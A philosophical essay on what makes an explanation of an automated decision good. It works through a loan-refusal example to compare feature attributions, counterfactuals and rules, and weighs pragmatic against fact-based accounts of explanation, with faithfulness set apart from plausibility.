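# Who judges whether an explanation is good, and how its format should depend on the problem

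## The parts of an explanation and the ways it can be good

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or how something works. For example, a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient, or a bank explains a refusal to a customer. Each explanation has a thing to explain, information about it, a form in which that information is presented, and a recipient. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about what makes an explanation good long before computers began to advise on decisions about people. Early advisory programs could show the rules they used. For example, MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A modern machine-learning model has no such list to show because it learns patterns from data, often across millions of internal numbers. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply explanations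 for these systems.

The field has never agreed on a definition of explanation. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suggest this is because different people in different settings may need different kinds of explanation. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, met the same obstacle when he tried to compare the quality of explanation methods, because an explanation that is good for one user may not even be understandable to another. A small example helps here, because anyone can check every claim about it.

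### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applications with this formula, where income is in units of €10,000:

score = 30 + 10 × income − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. It also records how long each applicant has been in their current job, but the formula gives that no weight. One applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 30 + 30 − 15 + 4 = 49, and the lender refuses her.

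Why? One way to answer is to set her beside an average applicant, who earns €40,000, has missed no payments, has lived at the same address for five years, and so scores 80. The 31 points between them divide up exactly:

| | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −15 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −6 |
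| Score | 49 | 80 | −31 |

This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. A bar chart of the last column would have bars of −10, −15 and −6. For complicated models, researchers have to estimate the shares. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) describes two popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model around the one case, and SHAP treats the inputs as players in a game and divides the prediction among them. In our example, subtraction is enough because each input adds or removes its points whatever the other inputs are. If a missed payment took off 15 points at a low income and only 5 at a high one, the two inputs would interact, and there would be no single obvious way to split the blame between them. Tsang and colleagues criticise the popular methods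 for looking at features one at a time and missing such joint effects.

Even in the simple case, each factor's share depends on whom the applicant is compared with. US law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts more than one way of choosing them. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the people who just passed earn €30,000 on average, with 0.4 missed payments and three years at their address, which comes to 60 points. Compared with them, our applicant loses 9 points for the missed payment, 2 for her address and none for income, which was the second-largest reason in the earlier comparison. Both lists are correct, because the first explains why she scored below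 a typical applicant and the second why she scored below people who barely got the loan.

An explanation can also be a rule, such as "We refuse anyone with a missed payment, less than five years at their address and an income below €35,000." This is true under the formula, because nobody who fits the description can reach 60. But the rule leaves out many refusals. Someone on €50,000 with two missed payments and two years at the address scores 54 and falls outside it. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call these two properties soundness, which is how truthful an explanation is to the underlying model, and completeness, which is how well it generalises beyond the case that prompted it.

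The lender could also write a sentence: "Your missed payment counted most against you, followed by your income and your short time at your address."

The explanation could instead tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to a result, then different values that would have led to another result with everything else held constant. With no missed payment, our applicant would have scored 64. With an income of €41,000, she would have scored exactly 60. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes as little as possible, but they also think a varied set will often be more informative. For example, our applicant would also have reached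 60 with five and a half more years at her address, or with three more years and an income of €35,000. Which change is smallest depends on how many euros of income we treat as equal to a year at her address, and the formula doesn't specify this.

Three more kinds of explanation come up often in the research. A heatmap colours the parts of an image, such as a chest X-ray, or the words of a text that most influenced an output. A loan application has no image to colour. A worked case is a similar example with a known outcome: "An applicant with your payment record and time at address, but an income of €42,000, scored 61 and got the loan." A written rationale is free text that gives reasons in ordinary language. Arya and colleagues include a method that learns to produce rationales from explanations that past loan officers wrote, so that the current officer reads reasons in familiar terms. The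 sentence about the missed payment looks like a rationale, but someone worked it out from the attribution, whereas a rationale can come from any source, including officers' writing habits.

### Three people with three uses for it

Arya and colleagues describe a refused loan applicant as someone who wants to know the main reasons for the decision and what they could do to reverse it. By that measure, the counterfactual about income is more useful to the applicant than the one about the missed payment. She might find a better-paid job, though an extra €11,000 is a lot, but she cannot undo the missed payment. Sokol and Flach call this property actionability. In their banking example, an explanation that mentions the number of active loans is actionable because the customer can pay one back, but she can do nothing about an explanation that mentions her age.

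The missed-payment counterfactual can still be useful to her. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for an explanation: to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and know what to change for next time. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, then "without it you would have scored 64" is especially useful to her, because correcting the record would win her the loan.

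The loan officer can open the file and check whether the payment was really late. He may also want reassurance that the recommendation is consistent with earlier ones, and for this Arya and colleagues recommend showing him similar past applicants. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later account of the same group's software, describes an online demonstration that gives data scientists, loan officers and bank customers each a different explanation method. Seeing a similar applicant may help the customer little. Srinivasan, Chander and Pezeshkpour (2019), in *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs*, judge that a comparison with the credit score of some "Person B" might help an engineer but would offer an applicant little or nothing.

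An auditor needs the formula's weights, because her question is about the lender's whole practice and no explanation of one refusal can answer it. The attribution chart reveals the weight on income, since it shows −10 points for a €10,000 shortfall, but a zero bar doesn't show whether the formula counts a factor. Time in the current job would get a zero bar because the formula ignores it. Time at an address would also get one if the applicant had lived there for exactly five years, although the formula counts it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort the people around a machine-learning system by role, and add that examiners may want to feed in invented cases and see how the output changes.

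These wants can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand well. Telling an applicant that "€41,000 would have been enough" reveals part of the boundary between approval and refusal. Worked cases raise a different problem, because they can reveal the financial history of the similar customer, who is a real person.

A person's job title also doesn't determine what they need from an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that sort people by role alone because they conflate expertise with need. An auditor who knows little about machine learning might still want the details of individual cases that such schemes reserve for developers. Our auditor could well ask for the applicant's file after reading the weights.

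### Content, format and four kinds of merit

The loan explanations differ in content and format, which are easy to confuse. Content is the information an explanation carries. Format is the form it takes, such as a sentence, chart, rule, heatmap or number. Sokol and Flach make nearly the same distinction between the "explanation family" (an association, a contrast, a causal mechanism) and the "explanatory medium" (numbers, pictures, text, formal argument, or a mixture). The last column of the table and the bar chart have the same content in two formats. The sentence about the missed payment changes the format and also loses content, because it gives the order of the reasons but not their sizes. The counterfactuals are also sentences, but their content is different. A format can also restrict the content. A plot has at most three dimensions, or four if it moves, so any one plot of a model with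 forty inputs has to leave most of them out.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers keep confusing two ways an explanation can be good. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the outcome. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to its readers. An explanation can also be judged by its usefulness, which is how much it improves a particular person's performance on a particular task, and by perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand, rather than how well they do on a test.

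Now suppose that the lender had written to the applicant: "You have been in your job too briefly."

A lender could believably write this. Srinivasan and colleagues asked workers on an online task marketplace to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and to write down the reasons. The edited answers came to 2,432 sentences, with fewer than a hundred distinct reasons. Jobs were one of the four most common themes, along with credit, income and debt, and "limited job history" was among the specific reasons. The researchers were surprised that these reasons seldom appeared as inputs in the datasets used to train lending models. "Length of employment" is also one of the tick-box reasons on a sample refusal notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative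 history of the 1976 amendments to the US credit law, which names a recent change of employment as something applicants would benefit from knowing about.

In this case the sentence is false. Time in the job has no weight in the formula, so it cannot have lowered her score. A US lender also could not defend the sentence as close enough, because according to the CFPB, ticking the closest reason on the form does not meet the requirement if the lender did not use that factor.

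The applicant might still feel that she understands. One could test her by asking what happens if she stays in the job for three more years, at the same address and on the same pay, with the missed payment still on file. She would presumably predict approval. But her score would be 55, with the whole gain due to her time at that address, and the lender would refuse her again. After five and a half years she would reach 60 and get the loan. The false explanation would then seem right, because years in a job and years at an address tend to increase together.

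An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose the actual reason for a refusal even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary's example is "age of automobile". Someone who reads that in a refusal letter may well suspect a mistake, even though the letter is accurate.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Yet users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust right answers more often than wrong ones and do better at their task. The case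 is fictional and deliberately extreme, but the same effect requires only some correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the system is right.

The missed-payment counterfactual, by contrast, is perfectly faithful, but if the record is correct, it gives the applicant nothing to act on. The officer can act on it that afternoon. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on the person and the task, whereas the job sentence is false for every reader.

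An explanation is valid when it meets the standard that applies to it, but people disagree about which standard applies, and so about who or what judges. On one view, the standard is the recipient's understanding, so even an accurate explanation fails if she understands no more than before. On another, the standard is whether the explanation fits the facts, so the job sentence is a bad explanation even for an applicant who finds it completely satisfying. On the third, the standard is success at the task, such as getting a loan, catching a mistake in a file or finding an unlawful practice.

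## The view that the recipient's understanding decides

Philosophers call an account of explanation pragmatic if it makes an explanation's success depend partly on who is asking and why. The best-known is Bas van Fraassen's, in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, part of his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that people often use the same words to ask different questions. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might want to know why he ate the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it when he could have refused. "Because he was hungry" may answer the second question, but it doesn't answer the first, since a pear would have dealt with his hunger just as well.

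### The parts of a why-question

In this analysis, a why-question Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩ has three parts. The topic, P, is the fact that someone wants explained. The contrast class, X, is the set of alternatives the person has in mind, including the topic, which must be the only true member. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason, such as an earlier event or a motive. The words of a question usually state only the topic, and the context supplies the rest.

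Suppose the loan applicant asks, "Why did the lender refuse me, rather than my neighbour?" The neighbour also earns €30,000 and has also lived at his address for two years, but he has never missed a payment, so he scored 64 and got the loan. Her missed payment answers the question, but her low income does not, because his is just as low.

Now suppose she asks, "Why did the lender refuse me this year, rather than last year?" Last year she earned €43,000, had the same missed payment on file and had lived at her address for one year, which came to exactly 60 points. The answer is that her income fell. The missed payment doesn't explain the difference, because it was on file both times. The lender's formula and her current file are the same for both questions, and only the contrast class has changed. The CFPB's two permitted comparison groups, which produced two correct lists of reasons for one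 refusal, are also two contrast classes.

The relevance relation can change while the topic and the contrast class stay the same. If someone asks why blood circulates, one good answer is that the heart pumps it and another is that the body's tissues need oxygen. Likewise, the applicant who asks about her neighbour may want to know which entry in her file made the difference, or she may already know that and want to know how the missed payment came about.

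An answer of the form "because A" claims that the topic is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the required way. According to van Fraassen, the word "because" means only that A is relevant in this way.

If the lender refused the neighbour too, the question of why it refused her and not him doesn't arise. Other questions can be answered with one contrast class but not with another. The standard example is paresis, a disease that strikes only people with untreated syphilis, and only a small share of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers don't, the doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis, the doctor can't say why he has paresis and the other members don't. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation must give good grounds for believing that the event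 would occur. Untreated syphilis gives no such grounds, yet the doctor's answer to the mother is a good explanation. The contrast class accounts for this, which is one of the better arguments in its favour.

Van Fraassen is less confident about what makes one answer better than another. He would check how likely an answer is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the last check with a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men, so that "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why it turned Janet down. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women applied more often to the departments that took few people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, we learn nothing more about her chances from her sex. The false sentence about the loan applicant's job fails the same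 check. People who have held their jobs longer may well get more loans, but once we know an applicant's income, payment record and years at her address, we learn nothing more about her chances from her time in the job.

### Does context only select from a complete explanation?

In the same book, van Fraassen argues that these answers are not all pieces of a single complete explanation, with context only determining which piece to give. His example, taken from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, is a fatal car crash. A physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as faulty brakes, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner holds the brakes fixed and means that the accident need not have happened if the shrubs had been lower, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and means that it need not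 have happened if the brakes had been better. Van Fraassen adds that an omniscient being with no particular interests would know every fact about the crash and still have no explanation of it, because no why-question would arise for it.

I think this argument proves less than it seems to.

Both claims about the crash can be true, and a patient investigator could write down both. Similarly, an auditor with the lender's formula could work out the effect of any change. But the investigator would have no reason to mention one claim and leave out the other. So the crash shows that nobody can choose an explanation without an interest, but it doesn't show that the interest creates what the explanation reports.

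### Explaining as something people do

The criteria above leave out whether the person who asked understands the explanation. Peter Achinstein makes understanding central in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), where he defines explaining something as saying something with the intention of making it understandable to somebody. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), says that for Achinstein a good explanation depends on both the explainer and the audience. The same account of a diagnosis could then be good for a doctor's colleague and bad for the patient.

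Angela Potochnik agrees, and defends the point against philosophers who treat communication as an afterthought. In her example, vampire bats that have hunted successfully regurgitate some blood for group members that have not. If biologists ask why bats share food, the answer concerns the evolution of cooperation, but if they ask why bats regurgitate blood, it concerns anatomy. The answer also depends on the contrast in the question, so "why share selectively rather than not at all?" and "why share selectively rather than with everyone?" need different answers.

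Van Fraassen and most of his opponents could agree so far. Potochnik then holds the topic and the contrast fixed, and asks only why bats share selectively rather than not at all. Some researchers want to know what advantage sharing brought. For them, the explanation is that unsuccessful hunters risk starving, so a bat that shares does better because others later share with it. Other researchers want to know how the trait spreads through a population. For them, the explanation is genetic inheritance, or perhaps learning from parents. Each group would find the other's explanation irrelevant.

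The philosopher David Lewis held that the whole truth about an event's causal history is the explanation, and that people pass on whatever part suits the occasion. On this view, a writer could give everyone both explanations. Potochnik replies that the combined version would be worse for both groups, because including a detail suggests that it matters. If a paper on the advantages of sharing also described the genetics, readers would wrongly infer that the advantages depend on the genetics.

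Potochnik is right that a true detail can mislead. If the lender's letter said "We recorded that you have been in your job for eight months", the applicant would assume that this counted against her. But that assumption would be false no matter who read the letter, and the lender could correct it by adding "this did not affect your score". A biologist could similarly label the genetics as a separate matter. Potochnik's argument therefore gives explainers a good reason to think about their audience first, but it gives weaker support to the view that the audience helps determine which facts explain.

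### How AI researchers took it up

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed the social-science literature on explanation for AI researchers, adopted a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Because this definition depends on understanding the cause, an applicant who believes the sentence about her job has not understood why she was refused, even if she is satisfied.

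Satisfaction with an explanation is easy to mistake for understanding. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) summarises what social scientists have found about everyday explanations. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, not the whole chain, and may prefer causes that suit their way of thinking over more accurate ones. They are dissatisfied when an explanation conflicts with what they already believe. An explainer who always followed these preferences would sometimes have to choose the less accurate explanation.

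Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, avoid this problem by defining understanding as the ability to draw the inferences about a thing that one needs for some purpose. Someone might memorise a computer textbook and still be unable to work out that a machine stopped because its hard disk broke, and we would hesitate to say that she understands computers. A system is then explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give it the information needed to draw the inferences the purpose requires.

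Their main case is a model that Song and colleagues built to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury would recover within twelve months. It adds up nine weighted inputs, which come from brain scans and a few clinical facts such as the patient's age. It was right for 88% of patients in a separate test set. Of the eight patients there who regained consciousness, it correctly predicted seven, although doctors had scored them below the level at which a family may legally withdraw life support. Song and colleagues described the model as having good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson ask for whom, and for what purpose:

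- Neuroscientists who want to build on the study can compare the model with earlier research, because it is simple and its inputs are brain regions they already study. For them it is highly explainable.
- A physician may have to decide whether to use the model in a new hospital with a different population, without testing it there first. She needs to know whether the same correlations will hold. Activity in one of the brain networks that the model relies on also varies with childhood poverty, depression and experience of meditation, and neuroscientists don't know whether such differences would upset the predictions. For her it is only partly explainable.
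- A physician at the bedside may have a poor prediction from the model and an encouraging blood test. To weigh them she needs to know whether the two are independent, since two signs of the same brain activity would add little to each other. She may also need practical experience with the model that no explanation can supply.

The two physicians could be the same person on different days. She has difficulty because nobody has the neuroscience she needs, not because the model is complicated or she reasons badly, so no change of wording or format would help her.

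Nyrup and Robinson judge an explanation by the purpose at issue among the people discussing it, which need not be the recipient's own. If a consumer group says that refusal letters should enable people to contest mistakes, a letter can fail by that standard even if the applicant who received it only wanted politeness. Nyrup and Robinson contrast their view with that of Besold and Uckelman, who require an explanation to satisfy the user's "subjective epistemic longing", meaning that it must teach her what she wants to learn.

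Other definitions start from what the recipient believes. According to *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020), a person needs an explanation when her beliefs did not lead her to expect the outcome. If they did, she already has an answer to her why-question. This fits the applicant who was sure of getting her loan but was refused. It fits less well if she expected the refusal because she wrongly thought that her time in the job would count against her. The paper does not treat whether her beliefs matched the bank's reasons as a why-question, but she would surely want it answered.

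In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Mahon, Ford and Hackett proposed a definition that builds on counterfactual explanations but also considers how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explainer could offer. In the loan example, a purely counterfactual definition could recommend telling the applicant about either the missed payment or her income, since a change in either would have got her the loan. But she already knows her income, so if she doesn't know about the missed payment, that is the fact worth telling her. Mahon and colleagues argue that their definition also helps explain why good explanations of what large language models write are hard to produce.

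### Needs, understanding and correctness

These authors are often grouped together, but they make three different claims among them. One is that different people need different information. Another is that the same information enables one person but not another to reason about a matter. The boldest is that correctness varies, so that the same answer to the same question can be right for one person and wrong for another.

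All of them accept that needs vary, which is enough to support explanatory pluralism, the view that one phenomenon can have several valid explanations. Nyrup and Robinson give the example of the cheetah, which can run at up to 120 km/h. A physiologist can explain this speed by the cheetah's muscles and metabolism, an ecologist by the fast prey it hunts, and a historian of species by the series of ancestors it descends from. All three explanations are true for everyone, but how interesting each one is varies from person to person.

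Achinstein, Miller, Nyrup and Robinson, and Mahon and colleagues also hold that understanding varies. In another of Nyrup and Robinson's examples, a system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images of a car park across the city. Anyone can grasp the rule that more activity in the car park means a higher risk of a jam, but only someone who knows how traffic gets from the car park to the junction can say whether the rule will still hold if a road closes.

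*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) describes, and then rejects, a view on which the correctness of an explanation varies with context. On this view, the truth of "the lender refused her because she missed a payment" depends on which factors and contrasts the context selects. The paper lists van Fraassen among those who have defended parts of this view. But a sentence can depend on context without being a matter of opinion. The truth of "I am happy now" depends on who says it and when, but whether the speaker is happy is still a matter of fact. Once the context has fixed a question, van Fraassen's definition makes A true or false for everyone.

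He does separate explanation from truth in another way. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the book, he argues that explanatory power gives people a reason to use a theory, but no extra reason to believe it. He accepts that Newton explained the tides, although Newton's theory is not correct. Potochnik comes closer to the bold claim, because she thinks the audience's interests help determine which facts explain. But even she says that our interests do not change the facts themselves or decide what type of dependence is explanatory.

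### Can anything explain anything?

The best-known objection, from Salmon and Kitcher's *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997, first published in 1987), is that van Fraassen's definition puts no limit on what the relevance relation can be. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day of that year, and wants an astrological answer. A true description of the planets' positions that day would then be a relevant answer. If any relation is allowed, for any two true statements there is some context in which one explains the other.

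Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this charge misreads van Fraassen. He wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before it can be explanatorily relevant, and that context determines only which of the scientifically relevant factors are explanatory. Astrology is not an accepted science, so he would reject the question about Kennedy, just as his critics do. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the charge misunderstands the role of context.

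The reply succeeds as a reading of van Fraassen, but its drawback is that accepted science, rather than context, now excludes the bad answers. Salmon and Kitcher had already set out the dilemma. Without constraints, any answer can count as an explanation, but constraints strong enough to prevent that bring back the old problems of explanation. One of these is why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, even though a person can calculate either from the other.

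Van Fraassen tries to show that context can reverse even the direction of explanation, so that the length of a shadow can seem to explain the height of a tower. In his short story, a man kills the maid he loves and builds a tower where he killed her, just high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. But the shadow did not exist when he chose the height. His wish for a shadow of that length explains the height, and van Fraassen himself says that the story shifts attention to a person's desires. The wish came before the tower and the tower before the shadow, so the direction of explanation has not been reversed.

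Lloyd and Anderson also argue, against opponents who want relevance to be objective, that people can find out what is objectively relevant only by consulting the best available theories. They imagine a study in which only one person in a group developed lung cancer. Asked why, Jane, who accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick cannot dismiss the question on the grounds that his tarot reader told him smoking is harmless, but he could if he justifiably held a rival scientific theory. Whether a request for explanation is legitimate therefore varies with what a community has good reason to accept, and Lloyd and Anderson think this is all anyone needs to describe how scientists behave.

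The loan example suggests that people need more. Suppose that every applicant, and every loan officer who has never seen the formula, has good reason to think that time in a job counts. The job sentence is then an acceptable explanation by their shared standards. Later an auditor checks the formula and finds that time in a job is not a factor. Lloyd and Anderson can say that the explanation has become unacceptable because the community's accepted beliefs have changed. But the auditor would say that it was wrong all along, and a court would presumably agree with her. Someone who can only compare explanations with accepted beliefs cannot say this.

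Nyrup and Robinson accept part of the objection. They imagine a patient in a coma whose relatives believe in astrology, and suppose that the explanation's only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. They concede that information about the stars would then be a good explanation, but add that such contexts are rare because people nearly always want their story to be accurate too. A critic can also object that giving relatives only a comforting story is paternalistic. The dispute would then be an ethical one about which purposes matter, and Nyrup and Robinson think it is better to argue about that openly than to settle it in the definition of "explanation".

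This answer is more candid than claiming that the problem never arises. It deals well with astrology, which supports few useful inferences, but less well with a false explanation that happens to work, as the job sentence would if the lender added "Apply again in six years". If the applicant stayed at her address on the same income, she would get the loan by then. If her purpose was to know when to reapply, she could draw exactly the inference she needed from the letter. But if she had moved house in the fifth year and kept the job, she would have scored 47 and been refused again. Nyrup and Robinson can reply that a sensible list of purposes would include planning a move, but the reason in the letter was false whether or not anyone considered moving.

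## The view that the facts decide, whoever is listening

The lender's sentence about time in the job would be false even if every applicant believed it and a few benefited from it. Some philosophers start from cases like this. They hold that an explanation is good when it stands in the right relation to the thing it explains. It is no worse if the recipient can't follow it or has no interest in it, just as a correct sum is still correct when it confuses a pupil.

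Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, compares explanation with mathematical proof. A beginner may be satisfied by an argument that a mathematician wouldn't count as a proof, and may make nothing of a sound one. Psychologists can study what convinces people, as Jean Piaget did with children of different ages, but mathematicians also need a notion of proof on which an argument either proves a theorem or doesn't, whoever reads it. Hempel wants a similar notion of scientific explanation, one that doesn't refer to persons. He agrees that in the everyday sense, which he calls pragmatic, an account may explain a fact to one person but not to another, who finds it unintelligible or irrelevant to what puzzles him.

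In his covering-law model, an explanation is an argument whose premises are general laws and particular facts, and whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. The conclusion follows with certainty if the laws are strict, and with some probability if they are statistical. In the loan example, the lender's formula serves as the law and the applicant's file supplies the facts. Together they imply a score of 49 and a refusal, whether or not she can do the arithmetic.

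Few real explanations spell all this out. "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" leaves out a law that everyone takes for granted, and Hempel thinks this is harmless. He also tells of a man whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, so the heating shut off. Hearing where the set stood may be enough to end the man's puzzlement, even if he doesn't know how a thermostat works. An explanation can therefore satisfy him without including everything the full argument requires.

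Hempel does give context a role, since the inquiry determines which fact is to be explained. He argues that nobody can completely explain the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, because it has endlessly many aspects, down to the place where each victim fell. One can only explain some stated fact about it, such as how long it lasted. Small differences in how the fact is stated matter. If someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, either the heat or the stretching is enough to explain *that* the rod grew longer, but neither alone explains *by how much*. Likewise, "Why did the lender refuse her?" and "Why did she score exactly 49?" are different questions, and an answer to the second needs her whole file. Van Fraassen's contrast classes could also be treated as a way of saying which fact is in question.

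### The trams of Melbourne

A problem for the covering-law model is that it lets a flagpole's shadow explain the flagpole's height, since one can deduce the height from the shadow as easily as the reverse. Lewis avoids this problem in *Causal Explanation* by arguing that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The shadow is not part of the causal history of the flagpole's height, so it doesn't explain the height.

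Lewis's main example, like van Fraassen's, is a car crash, with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. One person says the tyre was the cause, another the drink, and another the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks they disagree about which part of the crash's history matters for some inquiry, not about what happened. The birth of the driver's grandmother is also part of that history, though nobody is likely to mention it.

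Explanatory information can also be vague or negative. If someone asks why the CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, "coincidence" is an informative answer, because it means there was no plot. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep through its "dormitive virtue", a stock example of an empty explanation, gives us some information. He rules out the possibility that the opium is inert and a merchant keeps slipping the patients a real sleeping drug.

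Lewis then lists seven ways in which explaining can go badly. A refusal letter could suffer from any of them:

- The information is false, like the sentence about the job.
- It is true, but there is too little of it, as in "Your application did not meet our criteria."
- It is true only by luck, because the officer guessed.
- It is stale. She already knew her income.
- It concerns a part of the history that she didn't ask about.
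- It comes in a jumble, or in a quantity she can't handle, or so unconvincingly that she doesn't believe it.
- It leaves an earlier mistake standing. A letter could give her the true reasons and still not correct her belief that her time in the job counted.

Most of these faults depend on the recipient, but Lewis argues that this does not support the pragmatists, because someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network could commit all seven too. A visitor may hear about a line she already knows, or get more detail than she can use, but nobody would infer that where the trams run depends on her. He concludes, "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation."

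This is a good answer to Potochnik's point that a combined explanation of food-sharing in bats would mislead both groups of biologists. It would mislead them, but the fault would be in how it was presented, as with an overcrowded tram map. Lewis also says that if someone hopes to hear that the CIA was behind an event and it wasn't, telling him that it was has no merit, not even one outweighed by the falsehood.

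He is less convincing about understanding. He suggests that understanding why an event happened might just mean having information about its causes. If so, "a good explanation produces understanding" is trivially true. But the woman in Nyrup and Robinson's example who has memorised a computer textbook has plenty of information and still can't work out why the machine stopped. If understanding includes the ability to use what one has heard, some true explanations produce it and others don't, and the difference is worth studying. A defender of the facts can accept this without changing their view of which explanations are true.

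### What would have happened otherwise

On Lewis's account, the grandmother's birth is explanatory information about the crash. The philosopher James Woodward requires more of an explanation. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes Woodward's account, known as manipulationist or interventionist, as modeling causation on experiments that change one variable and hold others fixed. If the change affects the outcome, the variable is a cause.

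An explanation then has two parts: a generalisation that connects the causes with the outcome, and a statement of the values the causes actually had. Both must be at least roughly true. The generalisation must yield the outcome that occurred and correctly describe at least one change that would have led to a different outcome.

For an AI system, the outcome is the system's output and the causes are its inputs, so the explanation runs from input to output. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow explains why the program printed "six metres", but not why the pole is six metres high.

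Under this definition, what applicants like has no bearing on whether a loan explanation is good. The formula and the file together meet the definition. The rule "We refuse anyone with a missed payment, less than five years at their address and an income below €35,000" is true but fails on its own, because it covers only refusals and so nobody can learn from it what change would have led to a loan. The counterfactual "With no missed payment you would have scored 64" gives a changed case but no generalisation. The applicant will probably supply one. She may correctly infer that missed payments lower the score, or wrongly infer that anyone with a clean record gets a loan. Someone on €20,000 with a clean record and two years at the address scores 54, which is too low for a loan. Adding "Each missed payment takes off 15 points, and you were 11 points short" would provide the missing generalisation.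 Heatmaps meet the definition less well, because they show where the influential parts of an image are but not how the output would change if those parts were different.

Woodward's approach also counts one explanation as deeper than another if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile. "Because the tile was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since we can also infer from it that the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson tile.

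But this ranking doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation. A table listing the output for every possible input would answer all such questions correctly, yet nobody could learn much from it. To prefer a short rule to the table, one has to care about what people can hold in their heads. Hempel's followers could call the table a correct but unintelligible explanation, though a lender would still have to decide what to put in the letter. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes the related complaint that interventionists tend to recommend their account by pointing to the usefulness of causal information, but then leave pragmatic factors out of the account itself.

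### Why readers' ratings don't measure faithfulness

An auditor can read the lender's formula and see which entries count, but nobody can do this with a large neural network, so researchers need another way to tell whether an explanation of its output is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate the explanation. Raters cannot see what the model did, and if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

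For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject using human-written explanations as an answer key. People write down what they think the model should have relied on. When a model gets something wrong, a faithful explanation must include the model's actual bad reasons, which may look nothing like the key. Researchers also can't assume that a model is understandable because it was designed to be. Some language systems contain attention weights, numbers that govern how much each word contributes at a given step. Many people thought these showed the system's reasoning until later studies cast doubt on that.

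The distinction matters most when someone will act on the explanation as a true report. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Fleisher makes a similar point about loans. If a lender owes an applicant the reasons for its decision, telling her that her income was too low does not meet that obligation when something else drove the decision.

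One step in the argument against raters is hasty, because someone who understands a model may still need explanations of it for other people. The auditor knows the formula and can see at once that the sentence about the job is false, even though she didn't need a letter herself. So the argument rules out only raters who have nothing but the explanation to go on, not those who can run experiments on the model.

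### Replacing an input and watching the output

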